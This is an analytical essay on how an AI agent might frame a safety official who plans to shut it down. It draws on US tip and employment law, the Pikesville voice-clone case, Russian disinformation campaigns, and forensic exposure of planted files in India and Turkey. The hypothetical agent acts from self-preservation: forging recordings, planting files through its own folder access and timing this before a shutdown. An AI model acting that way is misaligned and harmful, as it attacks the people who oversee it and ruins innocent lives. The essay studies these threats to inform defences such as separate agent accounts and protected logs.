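The simplest thing an AI agent could do is send the police an anonymous tip. American courts distrust such tips, and the Supreme Court has developed its position largely through three cases.

In *Gates*, the police of Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an unsigned letter in 1978 that accused a couple of dealing in drugs. The writer predicted that the wife would drive to Florida, and that the husband would fly down a few days later and drive the car back with drugs in the boot. Police confirmed that the husband flew to Florida, spent the night in a room registered to his wife and set off north by car the next morning. A judge then issued a search warrant, and officers found marijuana. The Supreme Court held that the letter and the police work together were enough to justify the warrant, though it accepted that the letter alone would not have been.

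Everything the police confirmed before the search was legal. The Court reasoned that a writer who knew the couple's travel plans probably got them from the couple or someone close to them, and so probably knew about the drugs too. This reasoning is sensible when the writer is a neighbour or a disgruntled associate, but much weaker when the writer might be software that can read the suspect's calendar. An AI office assistant with access to the safety official's email could correctly report her flights and hotel even though she had committed no crime.

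*Florida v. J.L.* (2000) offers some protection here. An anonymous caller told Miami-Dade police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt, standing at a particular bus stop, was carrying a gun. Officers searched a 15-year-old who matched the description and found a gun. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the search was unlawful. The justices reasoned that an accurate description helps police find the person the caller means but doesn't show that the caller knows about hidden criminal activity. On this reasoning, a tip that correctly identifies the official's car and office does not by itself give police grounds to search the official.

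The Court gave a tip more weight in *Navarette v. California* (2014). A driver called 911 to report that a pickup truck had just run her off the road, and gave its number plate. Officers followed the truck for about five minutes, saw nothing wrong with the driving and stopped it anyway. The Court upheld the stop by five votes to four. It treated the call as anonymous but relied on the caller's claim to have seen the incident herself moments before, and on the 911 system's ability to record and trace calls, which means a liar would risk being caught. Justice Scalia, in dissent, objected that tracing won't deter a caller who believes she is anonymous. The majority's point about tracing is weaker still when the caller is an AI agent, because software can't be prosecuted.

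In both *J.L.* and *Navarette*, police made brief stops, which require only "reasonable suspicion", a lower standard than the probable cause an arrest requires. An arrest on an anonymous tip should therefore be harder to justify than either stop.

When police break these rules, however, the usual remedy is that the prosecution cannot use what the search turned up. This helps a defendant at trial, often months later, but doesn't undo the days spent in custody. If an AI only needs the official to miss one meeting, an unlawful arrest would work as well as a lawful one. The rules protect her mainly by deterring officers from breaking them, since most officers don't want to lose a case over a bad search.

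### Someone has to vouch

Courts trust named accusers more than anonymous ones because police can question them, look into their motives and charge them if they lie. Sims's former boyfriend and the Texas informant both had this advantage. An AI agent lacks it, so it would need either to have a credible human vouch for its evidence or to get the police to find the evidence themselves.

The person who vouches for fabricated evidence might be a police officer. Reason's *He spent nearly 6 years in prison* (2026) covers a federal lawsuit by Byron Prophet, who went to prison on the word of a Houston drug officer, Gerald Goines. Prophet argues that supervisors "turned a blind eye" for years while Goines framed innocent people. These are a plaintiff's claims, but they illustrate why an officer's word is so useful to anyone with a false story. An AI would have a better chance of misleading an honest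 officer than of recruiting a corrupt one.

Fabricated evidence can reach police through someone who believes it is real. In North Bethesda, Maryland, according to police, a woman texted her husband that a man had pushed his way into their home, and attached an AI image of a man lying on their couch. The husband called 911, and eight police vehicles arrived with lights and sirens. Officers found the couple sitting on the couch. MyMCMedia's *North Bethesda woman charged with using AI to report a fake burglary* reports that they charged the wife with making a false report. If the police account is right, the husband believed what he reported, and the dispatcher had no reason to doubt him.

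A deceived witness can vouch for less than he seems to. The husband could truthfully say that his wife had sent him the picture, but he had not seen an intruder. In the hypothetical company, the head of the legal department might receive the forged recording, believe it and call the police. She would be a named professional with no grudge against the official, but she could honestly report only that an email had arrived with a recording attached. A careful detective would ask who made the recording and where the source device is, and if nobody could answer, her good character would add almost nothing. A less careful detective might write down that the company's chief lawyer had provided a recording of the offence.

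An agent might try to invent the witness as well. It could make a phone call in a cloned voice and answer emails for weeks under a false identity. This becomes harder when a detective asks the witness to come in, show identification and sign a statement. Police who insisted on meeting the source before making an arrest would block many such attempts with little extra effort, though they could not always wait in an emergency.

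Most of these questions don't arise when police discover the evidence themselves. If an officer finds stolen files on the official's laptop, the officer can truthfully describe the discovery under oath, and nobody has to explain a mysterious email. But police need a lawful reason to look at the laptop, and an anonymous tip from the agent should not be enough to get them a warrant.

But the laptop probably belongs to the company. American courts have often allowed an employer to consent to a search of its own computers, and with that consent the police need neither a warrant nor probable cause. The official's protection would then depend on whether her managers believed the accusation.

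## Would an employer or the public punish someone over a fake?

In January 2024 a school system in Maryland removed a principal from his school over a recording in which he seemed to insult Black and Jewish people. A colleague had made the recording with AI and was later convicted over it. The prosecution and a lawsuit produced an unusually detailed account of how the forgery worked and how it harmed the victim.

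### The Pikesville recording

Eric Eiswert was the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore. In December 2023 he began investigating his athletic director, Dazhon Darien, over $1,916 in school funds. Police said the money had gone to an assistant coach of the girls' soccer team who never did the job, according to Michigan Public's *A Baltimore-area teacher is accused of using AI to make his boss*. The coach was Darien's roommate. Eiswert had also told Darien that the school might not renew his contract.

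A few weeks later, two teachers received an email with the subject line "Pikesville Principal — Disturbing Recording". The clip was on social media about half an hour later, according to the prosecution's statement of facts (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025, *‘Life will never be the same’*). A popular Instagram account that covers crime in Baltimore posted it. People shared the clip more than 27,000 times (Banerji, 2024, *Deepfakes Expose Public School Employees to New Threats*).

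The school system put Eiswert on leave immediately. Strangers threatened him and his family, angry callers flooded the school's front desk, and police patrolled his home. Detectives interviewed him on 17 January, the day the clip began to spread. He told them he had never said those things, that he thought someone had used AI, and that he suspected Darien.

Police arrested Darien on 25 April, 99 days later. They had tied him to the email account that sent the recording, and outside experts had examined the audio. One of them, Catalin Grigoras of the University of Colorado Denver, found traces of AI-generated content and concluded that someone had then edited the clip and added background noise to make it more realistic. Detectives needed nine months to get into Darien's phone. They eventually learned that he had paid for a voice-cloning website and uploaded a recording of a private conversation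 with Eiswert in the principal's office. The best evidence of the forgery therefore came from Darien's own accounts, and much of it came long after Eiswert had lost his position at the school.

In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to one count of disturbing school operations, which means he accepted that prosecutors could prove the case but did not admit guilt. The judge gave him four months in jail. Prosecutors had asked for six and dropped the charges of theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness, according to CBS News' *Baltimore man accused of framing school principal with an AI racist deepfake*. No court has therefore decided whether he misused the school's money. He is now in prison for a much graver, unrelated crime. CBS News' *Former Baltimore County athletic official gets 20 years in prison* reports that the phones police seized in the deepfake inquiry held evidence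 that he had sexually exploited boys as young as 14.

Darien targeted Eiswert, who was scrutinising him. The AI agent in the hypothetical case has the same reason to attack the safety official. For a while, Darien's attack achieved part of what such an agent would want. Eiswert was out of the building from January, and Darien was still on the school system's payroll when police arrested him in April.

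It failed to protect Darien, largely because he was an obvious suspect. Eiswert could tell police on the first day that Darien had a grudge, and they could then look for links between Darien and the email account. The safety official, by contrast, would have to tell detectives that she suspected the company's own software, and they might reasonably take that for a desperate excuse.

### What an employer has to prove

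A private employer in the United States usually doesn't have to prove anything before dismissing someone. Under at-will employment, the default rule in every state except Montana, a company may dismiss someone for any reason the law does not specifically forbid, or for no reason. The law forbids dismissals based on discrimination and some kinds of retaliation, for instance, but not those based on an honest mistake about a recording. Unless the official had a contract that required good cause, the company could dismiss her the same day it heard the fake, without consulting an expert or asking for her side. A whistleblower law might help her if managers knew the recording was doubtful and used it as a pretext, but it would help much less if they believed the recording was real.

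Adam Blaylock, a lawyer who works with school districts in Michigan, told Banerji that a district that ends a young administrator's career over something untrue faces a serious risk of litigation. But he also thought that a principal who had been neither fired nor demoted would struggle to show damages. If he is right, a worried employer can limit its legal risk by suspending someone instead of firing them.

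Many public employees have more protection under the Supreme Court's decision in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985). James Loudermill, a security guard, had written on his job application that he had no felony conviction. The board found one and dismissed him for dishonesty without letting him explain that he had thought it was a misdemeanour. The Court held that before the state dismisses an employee who can be dismissed only for cause, it must give notice of the charges, explain the evidence and let the employee respond.

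A chance to respond before dismissal gives the official some protection against a convincing fake. She would at least learn that a recording existed, and she could deny it, ask where it came from and suggest who might have made it. But this hearing can be short. Its purpose is to check whether there are reasonable grounds to believe the charge, and a recording that sounds like the employee may supply them. *Loudermill* does not require the employer to pay for a forensic examination at that stage, and the fuller hearing comes after the employee has lost the job. The Court also noted that an employer worried about keeping someone at work could suspend them with pay.

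A fake that fools the police can weaken even this protection. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), a state university in Pennsylvania suspended one of its police officers without pay after his arrest in a drug raid, and did not hear his side first. Prosecutors dropped the charges within a week. The Supreme Court held that the university did not have to hear him before the suspension, partly because the arrest and charges gave it an independent reason to think the suspicion had some basis. So if police arrested a public employee over a forged recording, her employer could stop her pay because of the arrest, without examining the recording.

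Eiswert's lawsuit might have shown how these rules apply to a deepfake, but it settled in autumn 2025 and no judge ruled on whether the school system had treated him lawfully. In January 2025 he had sued the school system, Darien and two teachers who had shared the clip, and his lawyers argued that his removal and later reassignment violated his contract and his right to due process, according to WMAR's *Former Pikesville principal sues Baltimore County school system*. The Banner reported that court records did not give the settlement's terms, and the school system said it could not share them.

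British employers have to do more before they dismiss someone for misconduct. In *British Home Stores v. Burchell* (1978), which concerned a shop worker suspected of dishonesty over staff purchases, the Employment Appeal Tribunal asked whether the employer honestly believed in her guilt, had reasonable grounds for the belief, and had investigated as much as was reasonable. Tribunals still use this test. The employer doesn't have to be right, so if managers investigate properly and still believe a very good forgery, the dismissal of an innocent person can be fair in law.

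Under the British rule, the employer's duty to investigate could stop a fake. An employee who says a recording is a cloned voice has made a specific claim, which her managers can check by asking who sent the file, whether an original exists and where she was at the time. Now that it is common knowledge that voices can be cloned cheaply, a manager who ignored her answer would find it hard to defend the investigation as reasonable. Tribunals also consider what emerges during an internal appeal, so a forensic report that arrives two weeks after the dismissal may still count. The main gaps are that most employees currently need two years' service to bring a claim, and that tribunals usually award money and seldom order an employer to take someone back.

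### Accusers who do not exist

The public can punish someone without meeting any standard of proof. The best measurements of how far false accusations can spread involve accusations against politicians. Many of these measurements come from research on Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation operation active since at least August 2023. Its videos often show an invented whistleblower or victim accusing a public figure of a crime.

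VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, analysed 77 foreign interference operations in a 2025 report published by its parent body, the SGDSN. Of these, 35 targeted Ukraine and the rest targeted others, including Western politicians and exiled Russian dissidents. The agency estimates that more than half recruited people, mostly amateurs, to play a part or record a voice. Other videos probably used AI-generated faces or voices. In 45 operations, the material first appeared on throwaway social media accounts.

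The operators worked hard to make an accuser seem real. One invented woman, who claimed NATO soldiers had sexually assaulted her, told her story on Reddit and answered questions for several days. Another character, a supposed environmental journalist, posted about ecology for almost two weeks before publishing his accusation. The operators then often placed an article in a foreign news outlet so that later posts could cite it. The SGDSN report notes that one outlet, The South African, admitted receiving about €620 from an intermediary for such an article, and that the owner of one X account admitted taking $100 to post a video.

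In October 2024 the operation targeted Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for US vice-president. A man in a video gave his name as Matthew Metro and said that Walz had groped and kissed him when he was a pupil at the school where Walz taught. The Washington Post's *Viral video attack on Tim Walz features fake former student* (2024) found the real Matthew Metro, a former pupil at that school, in Hawaii. He said he had never met Walz and that the man in the video had different teeth, hair, eyes and nose. The Dispatch's *Claims That Tim Walz Abused Former Students Are Entirely Unsubstantiated* reports that US intelligence officials traced the abuse allegations to Russian influence actors.

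It is unclear whether AI played any part in the video. VIGINUM calls it a probable deepfake, but several experts told The Washington Post that it showed a real man posing as Metro. The effect on Walz was the same either way. Using a real person's identity made the story more believable, because people who looked Metro up found that he had been at the school. It also made the fake easier to expose, because the real Metro could come forward and deny everything, which can't happen when the accuser is invented.

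France has faced many similar stories. In April 2025 NewsGuard's *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* described a video in which a supposed former pupil accused Brigitte Macron, the president's wife, of sexually abusing him when he was 12. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, counted 55 million views for the whole campaign. *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* counted 194 million views for 20 false claims between January 2025 and February 2026.

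In February 2026 a bogus French website published forged emails linking President Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. NewsGuard counted 38,000 posts on X spreading the claim, with 20.4 million views, and a French foreign ministry account issued a rebuttal. The forgery was easy to check because the emails supposedly came from a collection released by the US Justice Department, and the hundreds of genuine messages between the same two correspondents never mention Macron. A French official blamed Storm-1516 for a fabricated report on the same theme, according to Dawn's *France ‘detects bid by Russia’ to link Macron with Epstein* (2026).

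The operation now seems to rely much more on AI. Microsoft's analysts recorded over 1,000 AI-generated videos made for it in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Most can't have reached a large audience. When the network invented insulting remarks by the Hungarian opposition leader Péter Magyar that spring, Euronews found clips with only thousands of views.

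View counts are a poor measure of punishment. They include automated accounts and people who laughed at the video or came to debunk it, and they don't show that anyone changed their vote. Politicians can respond through press officers and national newspapers, so a private person with a tenth of the audience could suffer more, particularly if her employer saw the video.

### How far a correction repairs a reputation

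Quick exposure may help. Metro's friends recognised at once that the man in the video was someone else, and other users compared the video with old yearbooks. X eventually labelled it as manipulated, and some people who had spread it deleted their posts.

But the correction was slower than the accusation. One anonymous account's post of the Walz video drew more than 5.4 million views in 22 hours before it disappeared. The Post published its interview with the real Metro five days after the video first appeared. Deleting a post stops new people from seeing it but doesn't inform earlier viewers that it was fake.

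Some people also defend a story after others have challenged it. In December 2024 a man named Gugger shared a video in which a young woman accused the German politician Robert Habeck of sexual assault. He defended the post by saying "that girl in the video talks really convincingly", according to gnidaproject's *Disinformation update*. He later deleted it, and in September 2025, nine months after sharing the video, he published a cease-and-desist letter from Habeck's lawyer.

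Even people who accept a correction may not return to their earlier opinion. In three experiments published as *Belief Echoes* (2016), the political scientist Emily Thorson had participants read a damaging claim about a politician and then a correction. They generally accepted that the claim was false but still thought less of the politician than people who had never read it, even when the correction followed immediately. These brief experiments involved politicians the participants had no personal reason to care about, so they can't show how long the effect would last among an accused person's colleagues.

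The correction in Pikesville was slow and might have come sooner. Eiswert's union says that within 48 hours it gave the school system a forensic analysis showing the audio was fake. His lawsuit alleged that the superintendent refused for months to tell the public it was fake, and said only that she could not confirm the recording was genuine. The school system declined to comment on the suit, WMAR reported. It had some grounds for caution, since the analysis came from Eiswert's side and police did not announce conclusive evidence until April, but saying only that a recording is unconfirmed leaves people free to go on believing it.

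After the police cleared him, Eiswert obtained a settlement and became a principal again, at a middle school in the same county, but he never got his old school back. When Darien was sentenced, Eiswert said he was slowly rebuilding his career but that the experience would never leave him. The judge predicted that a "good section of the community" would always see him differently, whether he deserved it or not. Nobody appears to have surveyed the community about this, but the judge had little reason to exaggerate.

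Kathryn Albert, the school's former assistant principal, was not the intended victim, but the fake recording briefly mentioned her, and she has brought her own lawsuit. She says it tarnished her reputation even though it was exposed as a fake, according to CBS News' *Former Pikesville assistant principal sues over racist deepfake audio recording*. No court has yet tested her claim.

A correction can now also fail because an AI model repeats the false story. The Ukrainian Week describes how a search engine indexes a story from a fake news site, and a model then repeats it to someone who asks about the subject. Shambaugh, the Matplotlib maintainer, worried that a chatbot used to vet job applicants might do this. An employer might then deny an applicant an interview without ever learning that the story had been disproved, and she might never find out why.

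## Can incriminating files be planted, and can the planting be proved?

Files that police find on the official's laptop can be more persuasive than a video somebody emails them, because nobody has to vouch for the files. They seem to be hers, since she chose the password and used the laptop every day. The chain of custody (the record of who held the evidence, and when) also begins with the police.

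But planting a file can leave evidence that emailing a video does not, because the file has to get onto the machine at some moment through some program, and computers keep many records of what their programs do. Examiners have used such records to expose apparent planting in India and Turkey, in cases where the defendants lost years of their lives. None of these cases is known to have involved AI, and all the suspected planting took place before ChatGPT was released.

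### What a hash value shows

After police seize a computer, an examiner normally makes an exact copy of its drive, called a forensic image, and works on the copy. The examiner also calculates a short number, called a hash value, from the entire contents of the image. Anyone who later receives a copy can repeat the calculation and compare the results. Changing even one comma in a file would almost certainly produce a different number, so a match shows that the copy is the same as the original image.

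Investigators in the main Indian case used a hash function called MD5. It has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38, so an altered image has practically no chance of matching the original's value by accident. Researchers showed in 2004 that they could construct two different files with the same MD5 value, but they had to prepare both files themselves. Nobody has shown a practical way to alter an existing image and keep its MD5 value.

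A hash covers whatever was on the drive when the examiner made the image. If someone planted a file a week before the raid, the image will include that file and the hash will still match at trial. A prosecutor can truthfully tell the court that the evidence hasn't changed since the police copied it, and a juror could easily take this to mean that the file is genuine, even though the hash doesn't show who put it there.

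A hash value cannot show whether data was changed between seizure and copying. In the Indian case, police took the laptop in April 2018, but the hash values date from October. Mainstream's *Bhima Koregaon Conspiracy Case Must be Quashed* (2021) combines a press release from supporters of the defendants with answers to common questions by the computer scientist Jedidiah Crandall. He writes that only the investigators who made the image could have changed the data undetected, and only before they made it. There is no evidence that they did. Calculating the hash on the day of the seizure and giving the suspect a copy would remove the doubt. The son of one defendant says that his father asked for a copy during the raid and the police refused.

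### The letters on Rona Wilson's laptop

On 1 January 2018, violence broke out at Bhima Koregaon in western India, where Dalits, who belong to the most oppressed castes, had gathered to commemorate a battle of 1818. One person died. Police in nearby Pune came to believe a banned Maoist party had planned the unrest through the Elgar Parishad, an event held the day before. They and the National Investigation Agency (NIA), which took over in 2020, arrested 16 activists, lawyers, academics and artists.

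The case relied heavily on letters. The Wire reported that investigators claimed to have found 13 letters on the computers of two defendants, the activist Rona Wilson and the lawyer Surendra Gadling, and that these implicated several other defendants. One letter described a plot to assassinate Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Police seized Wilson's laptop on 17 April 2018 and arrested him on 6 June. He denied writing the letters. His lawyers sent a copy of the drive to Arsenal Consulting, a digital forensics company in Massachusetts.

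Arsenal's president, Mark Spencer, was sceptical at first. He told Olson, a legal journalist, that about 95 percent of claims of forged or planted digital evidence prove baseless. This is one examiner's estimate, and the claims he considers baseless may include some cases of real planting that left no trace. Still, it suggests that Arsenal doesn't simply find what its clients hope for.

Spencer (2021), in *Report I*, dated the break-in to 13 June 2016. That afternoon, someone using the email account of the poet Varavara Rao, later a co-defendant, repeatedly urged Wilson to open a document. Wilson thought he was following a Dropbox link, but opening the document triggered the installation of NetWire, a commercially available program for controlling a computer remotely. The intruder had access for just over 22 months, until the police seized the laptop.

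Arsenal recovered five copies of NetWire. Two were on the drive, antivirus software had quarantined another two, and the fifth was in a snapshot of the computer's memory that Windows had saved in January 2018. Arsenal also decrypted logs in which NetWire had recorded what Wilson typed, including passwords and emails, on 57 days.

The defence gave Arsenal a list of the ten documents that mattered most to the prosecution. All ten were letters in a hidden folder that the intruder had created in November 2016. The first appeared there in March 2017 and the last in April 2018. The folder was last changed at 4:50 p.m. on 16 April, and The Wire reported that police were at Wilson's door at six the next morning. The timing suggests that the intruder knew about the raid, but it could be a coincidence, because the intruder had been adding files for more than a year.

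### From a hacked laptop to a planted letter

The malware alone didn't prove that anyone had planted the letters, because many activists are under surveillance and a guilty one's laptop can be hacked too. Arsenal needed to connect NetWire to the letters, and the clues it found vary a good deal in strength.

Someone had used Microsoft Word 2010 or 2013 to save some of the most incriminating letters as PDFs, but Wilson's laptop had never contained a version newer than Word 2007. This is fairly weak evidence of planting, because Wilson might have written the letters on another computer (although Spencer knew of none) or received them from someone else.

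The lack of any sign that anyone opened the letters is more telling. Windows normally attaches an internal identifier to a document when a user creates it or first opens it, and none of the ten letters had one. Spencer found no other evidence that anyone had opened them, or even the folder. Investigators alleged that Wilson had written some of these letters himself, and it is hard to see why he would store them for months without opening any. However, traces could have been erased, since Spencer acknowledges that both Wilson and the intruder had used programs that securely delete data, which made the history difficult to reconstruct.

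Arsenal also compared when each letter appeared with when the intruder was active. The ten letters arrived during nine sessions, eight of which lasted less than ten minutes. Spencer worked out the sessions partly from the same file system records that dated the letters, so the two sets of times aren't fully independent. If they were, so many matches would be nearly impossible by chance.

The best evidence came in Arsenal's second report, which covered 24 more files and linked 22 of them to the same intruder. For one of these, the supposed minutes of a women's meeting, Arsenal recovered a process tree. The news site Article 14 saw the report before it was published and described it in an article that Scroll.in republished.

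Every program running on a computer is a process, and a process can start others. Windows and antivirus software record which process started which, and these records can be assembled into a process tree. If Wilson had saved the minutes himself, the tree would have led back to the programs he controlled with his keyboard and mouse. Instead it led back to NetWire. Spencer told Article 14 that the process tree "has effectively caught the attacker red-handed." NetWire started after someone logged in at 5:04 p.m. on 11 January 2018. Between 5:10 and 5:12, the intruder used it to open a command window and unpack three files, one of which contained the minutes, into a hidden folder. The intruder got one command wrong and had to correct it.

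This is much harder to explain innocently than an old copy of Word, because it shows how the file reached the laptop, wherever it was written. NetWire was also recording Wilson's passwords, so it's unlikely that he was letting a co-conspirator use it to send him documents in secret.

### The same hand on other machines

Arsenal then examined Surendra Gadling's computer. According to The Register's *Evidence planted on laptops of jailed Indian activists*, Arsenal traced a NetWire infection to a February 2016 email and found 14 incriminating documents that NetWire had delivered to a hidden folder. As on Wilson's laptop, Arsenal found no sign that anyone had opened them. The documents arrived on 22 June 2017, the same day files went into a hidden folder on Wilson's laptop.

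The shared date isn't conclusive, since two real conspirators might well save the same letter on the day one of them sent it. SentinelLabs, the research arm of the American security company SentinelOne, found stronger evidence. Its report *ModifiedElephant APT and a Decade of Fabricating Evidence* describes an intruder creating and arranging evidence in nearly identical ways on several unrelated victims' computers within about 15 minutes. The hacking group, which SentinelLabs named ModifiedElephant, had been active since at least 2012 and had targeted hundreds of people and organisations in India, often for surveillance alone.

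Nobody has established who ran the group. Arsenal offered no conclusion. SentinelLabs observed that the group's activity "aligns sharply with Indian state interests" and that its attacks correlated with arrests in political cases, but did not say that the state was responsible. The Polis Project's *Reference Material* calls the hackers state-supported. *Did hacker-for-hire mercenary gangs target Bhima Koregaon-16?*, a book extract in The Times of India, considers hired hackers, the Pune police, a government unit and the NIA as candidates. In 2022 Wired reported that someone had added a Pune police official's contact details to several of the defendants' hacked email accounts as recovery contacts, an allegation no court has tested.

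### The prosecution's answer

The NIA's spokeswoman replied that the state forensic laboratory in Pune had examined the devices and "no such malware was found". She told Article 14 that the agency takes no notice of reports from private laboratories. When one defendant, the academic Anand Teltumbde, cited Arsenal's first report in a bail application, the agency objected that the report was "not authenticated". The agency also says it has evidence against the defendants besides the files, including witness accounts.

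The statement about malware is hard to accept. Antivirus software on Wilson's own laptop had already caught two of the five copies, and Crandall says an ordinary virus scan could have found them. The Indian magazine The Caravan had also found malware on the same drive before Arsenal did. Court papers reviewed by Article 14 suggest that the laboratory's work was incomplete too. In October 2018 the investigating officer asked it to state that nobody had tampered with the devices, but the laboratory did not comment on this. A report that mentions no malware is weak evidence that there was none, unless it also explains how the laboratory searched.

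The defence's case also has a limitation, because Arsenal was working for Wilson's lawyers and a partisan expert can choose what to examine and what to leave out. But Spencer published the hash values and says that any competent examiner with the same images could repeat nearly all of his analysis. According to Mainstream, three independent experts reviewed the first report for The Washington Post and supported it. Spencer told The Wire that he checked the hash values when the drives reached him and they matched those from the original imaging. This rules out the suggestion, made by some media outlets, that someone altered the drive on its way to Boston.

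Each side's experts have yet to answer questions under oath at a trial. In *Bhima Koregaon hacking allegations*, Swami (2021) expected the police laboratory to contest Arsenal's findings, as happens in any criminal trial, but more than five years later that still hasn't happened. When the Bombay High Court gave Gadling bail in the case in May 2026, after about eight years in custody, the trial court had not yet settled the charges, according to Hindustan Times' *Eight years in jail without trial*. The other defendants' applications to have the case dropped had been pending for more than two years, and the arguments were nearly over, when the authorities moved the case to a different court in September. The Free Press Journal's *Elgar Parishad Case Transferred To New NIA Court In Mumbai* (2026) reports that the lawyers will have to argue the applications again.

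Stan Swamy, a Jesuit priest and one of the 16 defendants, died in custody in 2021 at the age of 84. Outlook India's *Seven Years On, Bail Finally For Sagar Gorkhe & Ramesh Gaichor* notes that he had repeatedly asked for a straw and a sipper cup because of his failing health, and that courts later criticised the delay in providing them. Wilson spent more than six years in jail before he got bail. All the surviving defendants now have bail in this case, and in August 2026 a judge rejected the NIA's request to cancel it for four of them, according to Joshi's *Bhima Koregaon*.

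Gadling remains in jail because of a separate case, in which prosecutors accuse him of helping Maoists who burned 76 vehicles at an iron ore mine in 2016. He denies it. The Supreme Court had still not heard his bail appeal when his lawyer last raised it, according to National Herald's *SC declines to take up unlisted request in Surendra Gadling bail case*.

These delays are partly due to India's anti-terrorism law, which makes bail hard to get and, as Article 14 describes it, largely leaves the accused to prove their innocence. Under such a law, planted files can keep someone in jail for years without ever being tested in cross-examination.

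### Two Turkish cases

In Turkey, judges did hear detailed evidence that digital files were false, and they convicted the defendants anyway.

The Sledgehammer case began in January 2010, when the newspaper Taraf published documents that seemed to show army officers planning a coup in 2003. The plan included bombing mosques in Istanbul to create chaos. Someone had given the paper the main documents on compact discs. Police later found more files, including some on a hard drive, under the floor of an office at a naval base. Prosecutors charged 365 people, nearly all of them serving or retired officers.

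Arsenal was among the experts who examined the discs for the defence. The dates stored on the discs indicated that they were written in 2003, but some of the documents referred to Calibri, a typeface that Microsoft first released to the public several years later, and to file formats introduced with Office 2007. They also named organisations that did not exist in 2003. These anachronisms are much stronger evidence than the newer version of Word in Wilson's case, because Wilson could have obtained a PDF made on a newer computer, but no one in 2003 could have used software from 2007. Some people suggested that the plotters had updated their plans later, but everything on the discs supposedly dated from 2003.

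In September 2012 the court convicted more than 300 of the defendants and gave three former commanders 20 years each. An appeal court upheld 237 of the convictions a year later. In June 2014 Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled that the trial had been unfair, partly because of how the judges had handled the digital evidence, and the prisoners went free. Many had been in jail for more than three years. At the retrial, in March 2015, the prosecutor asked for acquittals because the digital evidence was unreliable, and the court acquitted all 236 remaining defendants.

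The forensic findings changed little between the two trials, but the political situation in Turkey changed a lot. In late 2013 the government fell out with the preacher Fethullah Gülen's followers, who had considerable influence in the police and judiciary, and began to accuse them of fabricating the case. Gülen's movement denied this. The proof of forgery was probably necessary for the acquittals, but it took the government's break with the movement for the courts to act on it.

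The OdaTV case is closer to what happened to Wilson, because the disputed files were on the defendants' own computers. In February 2011 police searched the office of OdaTV, a news website critical of the government, and found documents that appeared to show its journalists taking instructions from an alleged secret network called Ergenekon. Prosecutors charged 14 people. One of them, an intelligence officer, died in prison that November, shortly before the trial opened. Soner Yalçın, who owned the site, spent about 22 months in jail. A court acquitted the remaining 13 defendants in April 2017.

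Arsenal examined computers belonging to two of the journalists, Barış Pehlivan and Müyesser Yıldız. Spencer told The Wire that the attackers had got into the two machines in very different ways. In both, they had placed incriminating documents and tried to keep the owner from noticing them, as in India. Arsenal concluded that someone with physical access to Pehlivan's computer had added files only days before the police search. SentinelLabs also studied a Turkish hacking group that it says planted evidence on journalists' systems to justify arresting them.

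The targets in all these cases were opponents or critics of powerful people, and in several cases parts of the state are suspected of the planting. A rogue AI agent would not have the police on its side, but the police might be more willing to investigate the planting if they had no stake in the result.

### What AI would change

The hackers in India did not need rare skills. SentinelLabs calls their tools "unsophisticated and downright mundane", and The Wire reported that NetWire could cost as little as $10. Crandall judged their technical skill unexceptional compared with that seen in other attacks on activists, but their persistence exceptionally high. According to the Times of India extract, the work would apparently have taken a full-time team several years.

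AI could reduce that labour. Somebody has to read the victim's correspondence, work out whom the victim trusts and write letters that sound like their supposed authors. Language models are good at this and can do it for many victims at once. A typed letter also has no face or voice that might seem slightly wrong to a colleague, and detectors designed for fake video don't apply to it.

Breaking into a computer is no longer a serious obstacle for the best AI models, which by 2026 could carry out long stretches of an intrusion with little human help. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber test showed that agents may overstep their instructions, but no published test appears to have examined whether an agent would plant a file to incriminate someone.

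The more worrying possibility for the safety official, however, is that the agent wouldn't need to hack anything. An AI office assistant may already have permission to create and move documents in her folders. If it saved the confidential files there, an examiner would find no NetWire and no suspicious email. In this case, a laboratory could correctly report that there was no malware, even though the files had been planted.

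The examiner would then have to find out which account saved the files. If the company gave the agent its own account, the log would list that account and the official would have a strong defence. If the agent worked through her login, as assistants often do for convenience, the log might show everything under her name. Companies can prevent this fairly cheaply by giving agents separate accounts and keeping the logs where the agents can't alter them.

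An agent may also have less time than the Indian hackers had. A folder that fills up over 13 months resembles a real correspondence. If the agent learns on Thursday that the official plans to shut it down on Monday, every file has to appear within four days. It could give the files older dates, but those would have to agree with other records. An investigator who compared when the files appeared with when the official announced the shutdown might at least become suspicious.

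### Traces outside the intruder's control

Someone who controls a laptop can change or delete much of what is on it, but copies that other people hold are harder to change. A backup from last week may show that a folder was empty then, even though the files now in it carry earlier dates. An internet provider or an employer's network may have recorded a connection to an unfamiliar server. Even on the laptop, deletion is rarely complete. Crandall explains that fragments of temporary records can survive in unexpected places across a drive, and Arsenal wrote its own software to search for them.

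Real activity also leaves traces outside the document. If the official had copied the files to sell them, there should be a buyer, and probably messages to the buyer, payments or a meeting. Investigators who find only the files should suspect that someone planted them, although a careful thief would also try to hide her dealings. The case for planting is stronger when independent evidence contradicts the file. If someone saved it from her keyboard at 2:15 p.m., while twenty colleagues were watching her give a presentation in another building, somebody else must have done it.

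Examiners may also find the same pattern on several machines, as SentinelLabs did. An AI agent that framed several people might name folders in the same way or carry out a task in the same order each time. But the official would probably be its only victim, in which case examiners would have no other machines to compare.

No one can know how often files are planted without leaving enough traces to prove it, because the known cases are those in which examiners found something. A case with undetected planting would look like an ordinary conviction. Even detectable planting goes unnoticed unless someone looks for it in time, with a full copy of the drive and enough money to pay an expert. Olson reports that Arsenal found its first evidence of the intrusion within a week of starting work. By then Wilson had been in jail for about two years, and his lawyers had needed court orders to get the copy.

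## Can examiners and software recognise a fake?

Arsenal could work out how a letter had reached Wilson's laptop because it had a copy of the whole drive. Someone accused over a recording may have only the recording. An examiner can look for signs that AI made or altered it, or establish who made it, when and on what device, and whether anyone has changed it since. An article from The Legal Intelligencer, in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, urges courts to keep these two tasks apart.

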